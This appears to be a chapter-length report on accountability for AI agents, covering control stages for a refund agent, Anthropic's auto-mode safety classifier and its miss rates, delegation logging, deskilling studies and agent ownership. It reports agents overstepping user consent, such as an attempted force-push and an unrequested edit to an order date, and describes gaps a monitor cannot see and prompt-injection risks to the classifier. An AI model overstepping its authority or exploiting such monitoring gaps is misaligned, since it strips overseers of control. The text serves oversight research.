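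People might check agents' work more closely if they expected such an audit. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's work more. But an audit could mislead if the team had time to prepare. Developers might study the code only after the auditor picked it and then explain it well, even though none of them had understood it when they approved it.

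## Audits and tests of the controls built into agents

People check only part of what an agent does, so much of the protection against its mistakes has to come from controls designed beforehand, such as spending limits and automated checks, which work even when nobody is watching. When a control fails, its designer can usually explain why better than anyone else, but may work for another company and know nothing about the case. Before anyone can question the designer, they have to work out which control should have caught the mistake.

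### One refund in seven stages

Shi and DiFranzo do this by following a single action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. Validation means checking the action against evidence that doesn't come from the agent, and recovery means undoing the action's effect or making up for it. The table applies the stages to the $80 kettle refund.

| Stage | Question | The kettle refund | Who decided |
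|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised what, and until when? | Refunds up to $100, with no end date | Customer-service manager |
| Action | Which step changed something? | The $80 payment | The engineer connected the payment tool, and the model's output triggered it |
| Trace | What links the payment to the request and the policy? | The customer's message, the order and the payment | Engineer and privacy officer |
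| Checkpoint | Where could someone have stopped it? | Nowhere, because the claim was small and didn't look like fraud | Manager and fraud team |
| Validation | What independent evidence supports it? | None until finance reviewed a sample a month later | Finance analyst |
| Recovery | Who can repair the effect? | Someone has to ask the customer for the kettle or the money | Manager, if she planned for it |
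| Contestation | Who can challenge it and get a review? | The customer could, but she has no reason to | Manager, if she set up a route |

The shop could have a control at every stage and still fail, because the controls have to apply to the same action. A checkpoint for large refunds does not cover edits to orders. If the trace records the payment but not which version of the returns policy the agent had, nobody can show whether the refund followed that day's policy. An overnight comparison with the warehouse's records would show that the kettle was missing, but only after the shop had paid the refund.

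Shi and DiFranzo would concentrate checks on actions that are hard to reverse, so the shop doesn't need all seven stages for every action. It can correct a misspelt address the next day, so a record of the edit may be enough. Reversing a refund means persuading a customer to send money back, so the comparison with the warehouse's records should come before the payment.

People contest only the mistakes that hurt them and that they notice. Nobody outside the shop will complain about the kettle refund. But the changed purchase date could cause the customer trouble if she later makes a warranty claim, because her receipt no longer matches her order. To challenge the edit, she would need to know about it, have a reference number for it, and be able to reach someone who can correct it. Shi and DiFranzo think she should get all this without needing access to the shop's internal trace.

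### What builders publish about their controls

Shi and DiFranzo looked for these stages in 63 public documents about agents, of which 46 were research papers and 17 were other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They counted a control as clear only if the document gave enough detail to show what the control did. A general promise of human review, for instance, counted as partial unless the document explained when the review took place and which actions it covered.

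| Control | Clear | Partial | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tools | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Traces | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Checkpoint placement | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| Contestation | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Three rows add up to 62 because the control did not apply to one of the documents.

Forty documents clearly describe the use of tools, but only 6 clearly describe checkpoints. If partial descriptions also count, the totals rise to 55 and 46. Most builders therefore mention checkpoints, but few explain where they put them. Only 29 documents cover contestation, even partially.

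The line between clear and partial was a matter of judgement. One person did most of the coding, and no second coder independently checked its consistency. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents that described an agent's workings in some detail, so the sample does not represent everything that builders publish.

The type of document explains part of the result. There is little reason for a paper that introduces a test for airline-booking agents to describe an appeals process, because the test involves no real passengers. The 17 other sources showed the same pattern, but they are a small group. Tool use was clear in 11 of them and recovery in none. A company may also have a good appeals process that it describes only in its terms of service or doesn't publish.

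So the audit cannot show how many working agents lack these controls. It suggests that the shop's head of customer service could probably learn from public documents which systems an agent can use, but not whether anyone can reverse what it does there. She would have to ask the developer before buying, because she will be accountable for any missing controls afterwards.

### An automated check in place of the approver

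Anthropic has described one control in much more detail than most. Auto mode is the automated check that replaces most approval prompts in Claude Code. It serves as both a checkpoint and a form of validation, because it judges an action before it happens and can block it. As Anthropic explained in March 2026, it sorts actions into three tiers:

- Actions that only read or search files run without a check, as do actions that the user has allowed through narrow rules. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would allow practically anything.
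- Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
- Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block the action. This tier includes shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

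The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary, in which the agent might claim that the user had already agreed to a deletion. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file could contain instructions meant to manipulate the classifier. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

This partly meets Shi and DiFranzo's demand for independent validation, since the agent cannot argue with the classifier and the classifier can stop it. But the classifier could be more independent. In March, it ran on another Anthropic model, which could share the agent's blind spots. It also had less evidence than the agent, whereas a good validator would have different evidence. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent picks one from a list, the classifier can't tell whether it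 picked the right one because it can't see the list.

A check like this would probably allow the shop's mistaken kettle refund, because the payment was under the limit and the data available to the check wouldn't reveal the missing parcel. It would be more likely to stop the other mistake, the changed date, because the tool call would show an edit nobody had asked for.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shall We Approve?* that a check which reads only a command cannot determine what the command will do. Anthropic has since given its classifier some information beyond the command itself. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the classifier now receives information about what work is at risk, and before code leaves the computer, it checks whether the destination is public.

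### Who writes the rules and when a person returns

Anthropic writes the classifier's fixed instructions and a default set of rules. Customers can add to these or replace them. An administrator sets rules for a whole organisation and each user can add personal ones, all written in ordinary language. Anthropic's configuration guide sets out which rules take priority:

| Type of rule | Effect | What can override it |
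|---|---|---|
| Administrator's ban | Blocks the action before the classifier sees it | Nothing |
| Hard block | The classifier always blocks the action | Nothing while auto mode is on |
| Soft block | The classifier normally blocks the action | An exception, or a user's message that specifically describes the action |
| Exception | Allows an action that a soft block would stop | A hard block or an administrator's ban |
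| Compulsory prompt | Asks a person, even in auto mode | Nothing, but it may not recognise every form of the command |

Some of these details matter a lot for accountability. A user's exception can override a soft block that the administrator wrote, so an administrator who wants a firm limit has to use a ban. A rule that requires a prompt before a common command for uploading code doesn't catch the same command written slightly differently. A customer who writes a new list of blocks and leaves out the marker for the defaults discards all of Anthropic's built-in rules of that kind, possibly without meaning to.

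Customers who keep the defaults also receive Anthropic's later changes to them. In March, Anthropic's list of actions blocked by default included uploading changes straight to a project's main branch, the shared version that everyone works from. Under the current guide, the agent may do this, although the classifier still checks what the upload contains. A team's agent could therefore have wider permissions than it did in the spring, even though nobody on the team decided to widen them.

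When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if there is no one to ask. This limit protects against an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions. Dangerous actions that the classifier allows don't count towards the limit, and the user may not learn of them until she finds the damage.

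### How often the check misses

Before introducing auto mode in March, Anthropic tested the mode's classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Adding the second stage cut the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 to 40, but it let through more of the actions the check is meant to stop. Either setting is defensible, since people may turn off a check that constantly interrupts them. But someone at Anthropic chose between them, and that choice affects users who never saw these figures.

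With only 52 cases, the 17% is a rough estimate. It corresponds to about nine misses, and the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives

√(0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.05

A 95% interval, calculated with a method that works better for small samples, puts the true rate between about 9% and 30%. That range accounts only for chance variation. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

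To tell from these percentages what she will experience, a user also needs to know how common overreach is. Suppose that one in every 1,000 actions reaching the classifier is an overreach. Out of 100,000 actions, the classifier would block 83 of the 100 overreaches, miss the other 17, and block about 400 harmless actions. More than four-fifths of the blocks would be false alarms, so the user could reasonably conclude that the check was too strict, without seeing the 17 overreaches it missed. Anthropic's guide sensibly suggests adding an exception when the classifier keeps blocking something routine, but each exception also removes some protection.

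Later results look better, with the check missing 11% of the planted commands in the August experiment with 1,053 testers. But those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the March cases came from real work and often depended on what the user had meant. Outside companies that Anthropic commissioned to run adversarial tests also found weaknesses, some of which Anthropic then reduced. Anthropic reports all these figures itself, and none of the later results updates the March estimate with a larger sample of real overreach.

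### Who answers for a missed action

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an optional research preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. By mid-November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic makes an exception for organisations that use its settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

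Most of the classifier misses that Anthropic examined in March were mistakes about what the user had consented to. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent tried to force-push, which replaces the code's shared history and can erase other people's work. The classifier accepted the vague request as permission.

The user can explain what she asked for. She might have been more precise, but she has a good excuse. Anthropic's guide tells customers that a general request to clean up does not authorise a force-push, so she was entitled to expect it to be blocked. Her excuse would be weaker on a live system, because Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes there themselves.

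The administrator had the firmest control because she could have banned force-pushes, and no user could have overridden the ban. If the team's shared history was valuable, she should be able to explain why she didn't ban them. An administrator's decision can cover many people. Anthropic reports that the health company Garner Health used central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. On an individual plan, the user is her own administrator and may not know these settings exist.

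Anthropic could not have known about this colleague's work. But it wrote the classifier's instructions, chose how many misses to accept, and knew roughly how often they would happen, as the shop's manager did with wrong refunds. It also had more control than any customer over how the classifier interprets consent. It reported in March that it had tried to fix this kind of mistake by rewriting the instructions, but that the drawbacks of each rewrite outweighed the benefits.

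The change of default makes Anthropic more accountable. Before August, auto mode ran only where a user or an administrator had turned it on, and an employer could ask that person why. Now it may be on because nobody changed the default, so the better questions are why Anthropic chose that default and why the administrator left it in place. Anthropic has a serious argument for its choice, since manual approval seems to miss far more than auto mode does. Even if the default was the right decision, Anthropic can still be answerable for an action that auto mode misses.

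The user, the administrator and Anthropic can therefore each owe an explanation for a different decision. An employer can question the user and the administrator, but it has much less power to make Anthropic explain why the classifier allowed a particular command. Claude Code keeps a list of recently denied actions, with the command and often the rule it matched. That helps someone who wants to loosen the rules, but the colleague who lost her work needs to know why the classifier allowed an action. As products take over checking from human approvers, more of the explanation has to come from vendors, whom the people affected can't easily question.

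### Why a log cannot show whose task it was

A full log of an agent's actions may not show which task each action belonged to. Suppose a shop's customer-service manager has asked its agent to handle refund claims, and the delivery manager has asked it to correct misspelt addresses at the same time. The log shows that the agent opened an order, changed it and paid a refund. If the change was part of the refund job, the agent altered a record to get a payment through. If it was part of the address job, the agent made a clumsy error while correcting an address, and the delivery manager has to explain it instead of the customer-service manager.

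Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, show why the log can't settle this. They call each grant of authority to an agent a delegation. An ordinary log contains three kinds of information: the events, their details (such as the time, the tool and the account), and the links between an event and whatever triggered it. None of these identifies the delegation. Their argument is then short:

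1. Take any log that does not record delegations.
2. Assign its events to two delegations in one way, and then in another.
3. The log is identical in both cases, because the assignment was never part of it.
4. So nobody can recover the true assignment from the log alone.

Three events can be assigned to two delegations in 2³ = 8 ways, and 20 events in more than a million. Investigators consider some assignments more likely than others. They may guess from the timing, for example, that a change to an order seconds before its refund was part of the refund job. Such guesses become less reliable as more jobs overlap.

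The proof is not deep, since it assumes that the log omits the information that then can't be recovered. It is useful in practice because it shows that more logging of the usual kind won't help. Mishra and Sharad point out that numbering each session isn't enough, because one delegation may run over several sessions when the agent retries a step. An agent may also hand part of the job to a sub-agent, which starts its own session, and a session number doesn't record that the second session got its authority from the first.

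Anthropic faced a related problem in auto mode. A sub-agent receives the main agent's instructions where a user's message would normally be, so every task would look user-authorised to a classifier that watches only the sub-agent. Auto mode therefore also checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while the user's real request is still visible.

### Recording authority separately from events

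Mishra and Sharad propose keeping two records. The execution graph connects events by cause, so it might show that a rejected payment led to a search, which led to an edit. The authority graph connects delegations, such as the customer-service manager authorising the agent and the agent passing part of its authority to a sub-agent. Each event carries the identifier of the delegation it ran under, which links the two graphs.

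The graphs have to be separate because causal links and lines of authority don't always match. If the agent checks ten refund claims in parallel, no check causes another, yet the customer-service manager's delegation covers all ten. Conversely, a refund might trigger a separate agent that reorders kettles under the warehouse manager's authority. The refund caused the order, but the customer-service manager didn't authorise it.

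To create these records, the company puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway records the delegation's identifier, the name of the person who made the delegation, and a standard description of the action, such as reading, writing or sharing. If it can't identify the delegation, it marks the event as unknown, so that a missing record isn't mistaken for an unauthorised action. The gateway has to issue the identifiers itself and tie them to people whose identity it has confirmed. Otherwise, a compromised program could attach its actions to somebody else's delegation.

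With these records, the shop could look up every action taken under the refund delegation, including those of sub-agents, and check whether the changed date was among them. Mishra and Sharad estimate that answering such a question takes 1 to 3 steps with their system and 6 to 14 with ordinary logs. In a small test, the gateway added 247 bytes to each event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to at least 95% of tool calls.

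Most of their evidence comes from simulations, and both of them work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log-analysis software. They acknowledge that their system reconstructs delegations perfectly by design for the events it covers, so the simulation mainly measures how badly the alternatives perform. In a simulated job with many retries, the actions under one delegation were typically scattered over 55 unconnected pieces of the execution graph, though real jobs may be less scattered. The system also records nothing about what an agent does with a tool it reaches without going through the gateway.

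A delegation record can also lead investigators to blame the wrong person, because it shows whose authority an action ran under, whether or not that person wanted the action. If hidden instructions in a customer's message lead the agent to send out private data, the record will list the manager's name beside the leak. Questions should start there, but a hurried investigator could easily treat the record as a finding of fault, and the manager would become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

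### Proving who delegated what

A record made during the work helps to explain an action afterwards, while authenticated delegation is meant to settle the agent's authority before it acts. Shi and DiFranzo cite South and colleagues (2025), who treat authority as something that has a defined scope, can be audited by others, and can be withdrawn by the person who gave it. On this view, a broad request to an agent does not authorise every step the agent might take to fulfil it.

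In the shop, the manager might issue a credential that lets this agent pay refunds of up to $100 on her behalf until the end of the year, but only for orders with a recorded return. The payment system could then refuse the kettle refund itself, if it had access to the warehouse's records. If the manager left, the shop could withdraw the credential or have her successor reissue it, and the successor would have to decide whether she agreed with its terms. The original $100 limit had no end date, so nobody had to reconsider it.

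This only works across companies if their systems describe authority in the same way, and existing standards don't yet ensure that. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for traces, can carry a delegation's identifier between systems, but as Mishra and Sharad point out, it doesn't define who may issue the identifier or how a sub-agent inherits it. OCSF, a shared format for security logs, treats delegation as an optional note. Two companies could follow both standards and still be unable to agree on whose authority an agent had when it moved between their systems.

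The lack of a common standard matters because several organisations often contribute to a single agent. An agent may combine one company's model with another's tools and a third party's sub-agents, and any of them may own the log that an overseer needs. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a three-day workshop in Valencia where 30 experts discussed such problems. They call for research on how to identify everyone in such a chain, what each of them controls, and when the duty to step in or repair the damage should pass from one to the next. They also list the identity of agents among the risks an organisation should analyse before approving a system.

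Better identification can also expose private information about people who have done nothing wrong. The record that explains a medical agent's mistake may contain a patient's history, and an office agent's record may reveal how an employee spends her day. Jenkins and colleagues suggest keeping audit records in layers, so that each person sees only what they need, and storing evidence for regulators longer than routine data. The shop's customer could then learn that an agent changed her order, on whose authority, and whom to contact, without seeing anyone else's claim.

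## Studies of skill and knowledge lost when software does the work

A record of what an agent did is useful only to someone who can tell whether the agent should have done it. When the shop handed its refunds to an agent, the customer-service manager and her clerks had years of experience with claims. If none of them judges a claim for the next two years, the manager may still be accountable for the refunds but no longer able to spot what is wrong with one.

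### The operator who no longer operates

Psychologists noticed this problem in factories and cockpits decades ago. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator the rest, including faults and unusual conditions.
2. Handling a fault takes more skill than running the plant on a normal day.
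3. People keep a skill by using it, and the normal days were the operator's practice.
4. So automation leaves the operator with harder work and makes her worse at it.

Some of the skills Bainbridge had in mind are physical, such as adjusting a process smoothly without overshooting. Others apply equally to office work. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn it better by trying things and seeing the results than in a classroom.

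An operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system has no time to do this. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

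Her argument suggests that people could lose four different things when an agent takes over their work.

| What people may lose | How it might appear in the shop | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Individual skill | A clerk can no longer spot a doubtful claim | Measured, but mainly with software that assists |
| Awareness of the current state of the work | Nobody notices that most of this month's complaints concern one batch of kettles | Described by workers in interviews |
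| Shared knowledge of the reasons behind the work | Nobody remembers why the shop accepts late claims on heaters | Mostly argued |
| Entry-level work | New clerks never handle the simple claims that used to teach the job | Argued |

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Experiments on approval have measured short-term lapses of attention, and they also expect people who use agents for long periods to lose the critical judgement and knowledge of the work that oversight requires.

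Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, which they have not measured. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign that the agent did well, and train the next version on those approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users will then check even less.

Their slogan combines two claims, that people lose skill because they stop doing the work and that overseeing an agent is itself harmful. Much of their evidence concerns the use of AI more generally, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, so it bears more on the first claim than on the second. If the clerks only lack practice, the shop can let them decide some claims themselves. If reviewing the agent's work dulls their judgement, the shop also has to limit how much they review.

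Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both:

- Friction makes an overseer think before she approves. For example, a clerk might have to record her own decision before she sees the agent's.
- Rotation moves people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.
- Protected practice means regularly doing the underlying work without AI.

Bainbridge had similarly suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. The shop could do this cheaply, but it would have to choose the cases carefully. If the agent handles 10,000 claims a year and the shop gives a random 2% to four clerks to decide on their own, each clerk gets 50, or about one a week. If one claim in 100 is difficult, each clerk will see a difficult one only about every two years. The shop would do better to add old disputed claims whose outcomes it knows, which would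 also let it tell the clerks when they were wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether overseers catch them. Bainbridge thought artificially raising a computer's failure rate would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. The shop could reduce this loss of trust by telling clerks about the planted errors and revealing each one afterwards. Neither paper tests these remedies on people who oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

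### Doctors before and after an AI tool

The best-known measurement of deskilling, the loss of a skill that someone already had, comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. They then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

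*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

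The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not. The patients differed somewhat between them, and although Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, other differences may remain. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that Budzyń's team did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, hardly changed.

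A Norwegian trial appears to contradict the Polish result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted patients with at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

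| Norwegian doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the tool was significantly different from its rate before. But the trial was too small to rule out a loss, as the odds ratio shows:

odds ratio = (share after ÷ (1 − share after)) ÷ (share before ÷ (1 − share before))

A ratio of 1 means no change, and a lower ratio means doctors found growths less often. The adjusted Polish ratio was 0.69. For the experienced Norwegian doctors it was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland, so the finding of "no significant deskilling" does not rule out substantial deskilling.

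The experienced Norwegians also found no more growths with the tool than without it. They may have paid little attention to it and so had little chance to become dependent on it. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

Another explanation, from Pedersen and colleagues, is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any deskilling may therefore be temporary. This seems plausible because doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to searching less carefully. If so, they would need a change of routine more than retraining, and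 a hospital that switches its AI on and off would probably get weaker results on the days without it.

There is little evidence beyond these two studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### Learning something new with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied whether AI stops people from gaining a skill, rather than whether people such as doctors lose one they already have. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in the company's fellowship programme.

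In one study, 52 people who regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once, had up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with it. Half could ask a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. That is about 15% of the available points, although Shen and Tamkin give the figure as 17%. The group was also not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

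The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The researchers had not planned this part of the analysis, but the result matters for accountability because an overseer's main task is to find errors.

Average scores varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
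|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

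The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway. Still, two people who let the AI write the code and then asked questions about it did very well. Letting software do the work may be compatible with learning if people try to understand the result.

Larger and less controlled studies also suggest that AI's effect on skill depends on how people use it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who also appeared on the rosters of two elite competitions. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who asked for AI help did worse once it was no longer available. Neither result shows that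 AI caused the difference, because people who are struggling may be more likely to ask for help.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25% still did so after explicit warnings. These were paid online participants with little reason to care about learning Trio, but a company that schedules practice without AI may have to check that employees don't use it.

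### What carries over to agents

In the medical studies and Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI only assisted. The Polish doctors still carried out every colonoscopy, and the developers still had to put the code in place and submit it. When an agent executes the work, people lose even that practice. The Polish doctors also regularly worked without the tool, whereas a clerk whose agent handles every small refund may never decide one again. Although they did not test it, Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because people no longer have to think through each question they ask.

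It is also uncertain how much these skills matter for oversight, because finding a growth without help is a different task from checking finished work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, however, skilled programmers caught more of an agent's hidden defects than beginners did. Together with Shen and Tamkin's result, this suggests that people who learn less because of AI will later be worse at checking it, but neither study followed the same people from learning with AI to checking its work.

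Interviews provide more direct evidence about agents, though they record what people say about their work rather than how well they do it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. One developer described their understanding of agent-written code as "very surface level". Even changing a font size had taken this person a long time, because they first had to work out how the code was organised.

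Another developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The developer reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". The agent had let them take responsibility for work they had never been able to judge. Because the developer had not lost any skill, a company that measures only declining skill would miss this problem.

The interviews also suggest that people lose track of the current state of the work. Most participants never actively followed an agent's reasoning while it worked. They gave agents small tasks and checked the result, often relying on the plan, the test results or a quick look. That may be sensible for small tasks, but it is riskier when an agent works for hours and then hands back a problem, because the person has to take over when she knows least about it.

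One participant still read and approved every line of code for important systems. In meetings, colleagues made decisions that depended on this person knowing exactly how the code worked. A developer with that knowledge can give a forum an explanation immediately, whereas one who relied on test results would have to investigate first.

Agents have improved since those interviews, and developers may now give them longer tasks, but the concern remains. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents worried about losing their own understanding of the code. The only more common worry was subtle bugs getting through review. These worries do not measure how much understanding people have actually lost, and companies' usage records cannot measure it either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such records capture people's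 use of existing abilities much better than their development of new ones. It also cautions that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

### Reasons and beginners

Some knowledge belongs to a group rather than to one person. The clerks might know that the shop accepts late claims on heaters because customers buy them in summer and first switch them on in autumn. The manager could copy the rule into the agent's instructions without the reason. Two years later, her successor might remove it because it looks like a mistake.

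When agents do the work, there may be no reason behind a decision for people to remember. A participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a conflicting one in another. Nobody could defend the combination because nobody had chosen it. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose could show how common such gaps are.

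Agents might also help preserve shared knowledge. Several developers in the interviews wrote detailed specifications before an agent started work, and one called the file of standing instructions the team's most important asset. Experienced staff often keep such knowledge in their heads, and a written file remains when they leave. But the file will help a successor justify a rule only if it also gives the reason for it.

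The effects of losing entry-level work would take longer to appear. An agent usually takes over the simple claims first, and new clerks learn from those what a normal claim looks like. If only disputed cases reach people, beginners have to start with the hardest work. The shop would not notice the problem until its experienced clerks left, and by then it would also have fewer employees who could refuse a dishonest instruction.

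Studies of beginners do not settle this. Shen and Tamkin's participants learned less with AI, but the inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more growths with it and showed no clear loss afterwards. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, although they studied only six doctors and used existing records. In both medical studies, the beginners still did the work themselves. Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants handed all the coding to the AI, but for at most 35 minutes. The results offer little evidence about a workplace that gives beginners no simple work for years.

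### Skills that people may not need

Some lost skills are not worth saving. Shen and Tamkin expect that, as AI coding tools spread, remembering exact command syntax will matter less than designing the whole system. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe a new role, the "developer-manager", who writes less code and spends more time on design and critical review. Developer-managers may become better at dividing up a task, stating what they want and anticipating how an agent will fail.

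One developer in the interviews suggested that, with perfect tests, nobody would need to look at the code. That is true, but somebody would still need enough skill to know that the tests were complete. The tests that came with the task in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment caught none of the hidden defects.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a long plan. This difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. They also cite users' reports of losing focus, which cannot show whether the problem will last.

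Whether a skill is worth keeping depends partly on what happens when the software fails. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to stop, because then nobody has to take over in a hurry. The shop can pause its agent and pay refunds a few days late, so its clerks don't need to stay fast at handling them. Hospital staff do need to be able to take over quickly, because a patient can't be left waiting halfway through a procedure.

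To answer for the kettle refund, the manager has to know that a valid claim needs a returned parcel, why that rule exists, and where the shop records returns. She is more likely to remember this if she still decides some claims herself. To explain a refund, she doesn't need to process claims quickly or remember which buttons issue a payment.

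## Interviews and surveys on who owns an agent in an organisation

The shop has one refund agent, so it can easily see that the customer-service manager should answer for it. A large company may run thousands of agents, including many that employees built for themselves, and may not know who should answer for each one. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed people about how their organisations handle this. These accounts are weaker evidence than records of what the organisations did, and many of the surveys come from companies that sell a solution to this problem.

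### What governance staff fear

Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten experts, including staff who set and enforce the rules on AI at companies that are rapidly adding agents. Some companies had thousands of agents because employees could create them with little or no programming, but these companies had not expanded supervision to match.

The interviewees worried about inherited permissions, because an agent usually runs with the access of the employee who created it. One interviewee, who works in healthcare, described how an employee who is allowed to read patients' records could build an agent and share it with a colleague who isn't. The colleague could then get the records by asking the agent, even though nobody decided to give her access. If the log shows only the creator's account, it will look as though he read the records himself.

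The interviewees also feared agents without an owner, which might go on "tasking themselves indefinitely" with nobody to switch them off. In the shop, an engineer might build an agent that emails customers about late parcels and then move to another job. The emails would continue, and perhaps nobody else would know where they came from. The interviewees were most afraid of agents that could make irreversible changes, such as deleting a database. One wanted a person to check every change an agent makes to machinery settings.

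Elsayed and Jones do not count how often any of this happened, and ten interviews could not show how common the problem is. They work at Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, and they credit the company's experts with some of the insights. Their remedies, such as a list of all agents and a standard information card for each, are close to what such a company would sell. The healthcare example is still convincing, because anyone can follow how the access passes from one person to another.

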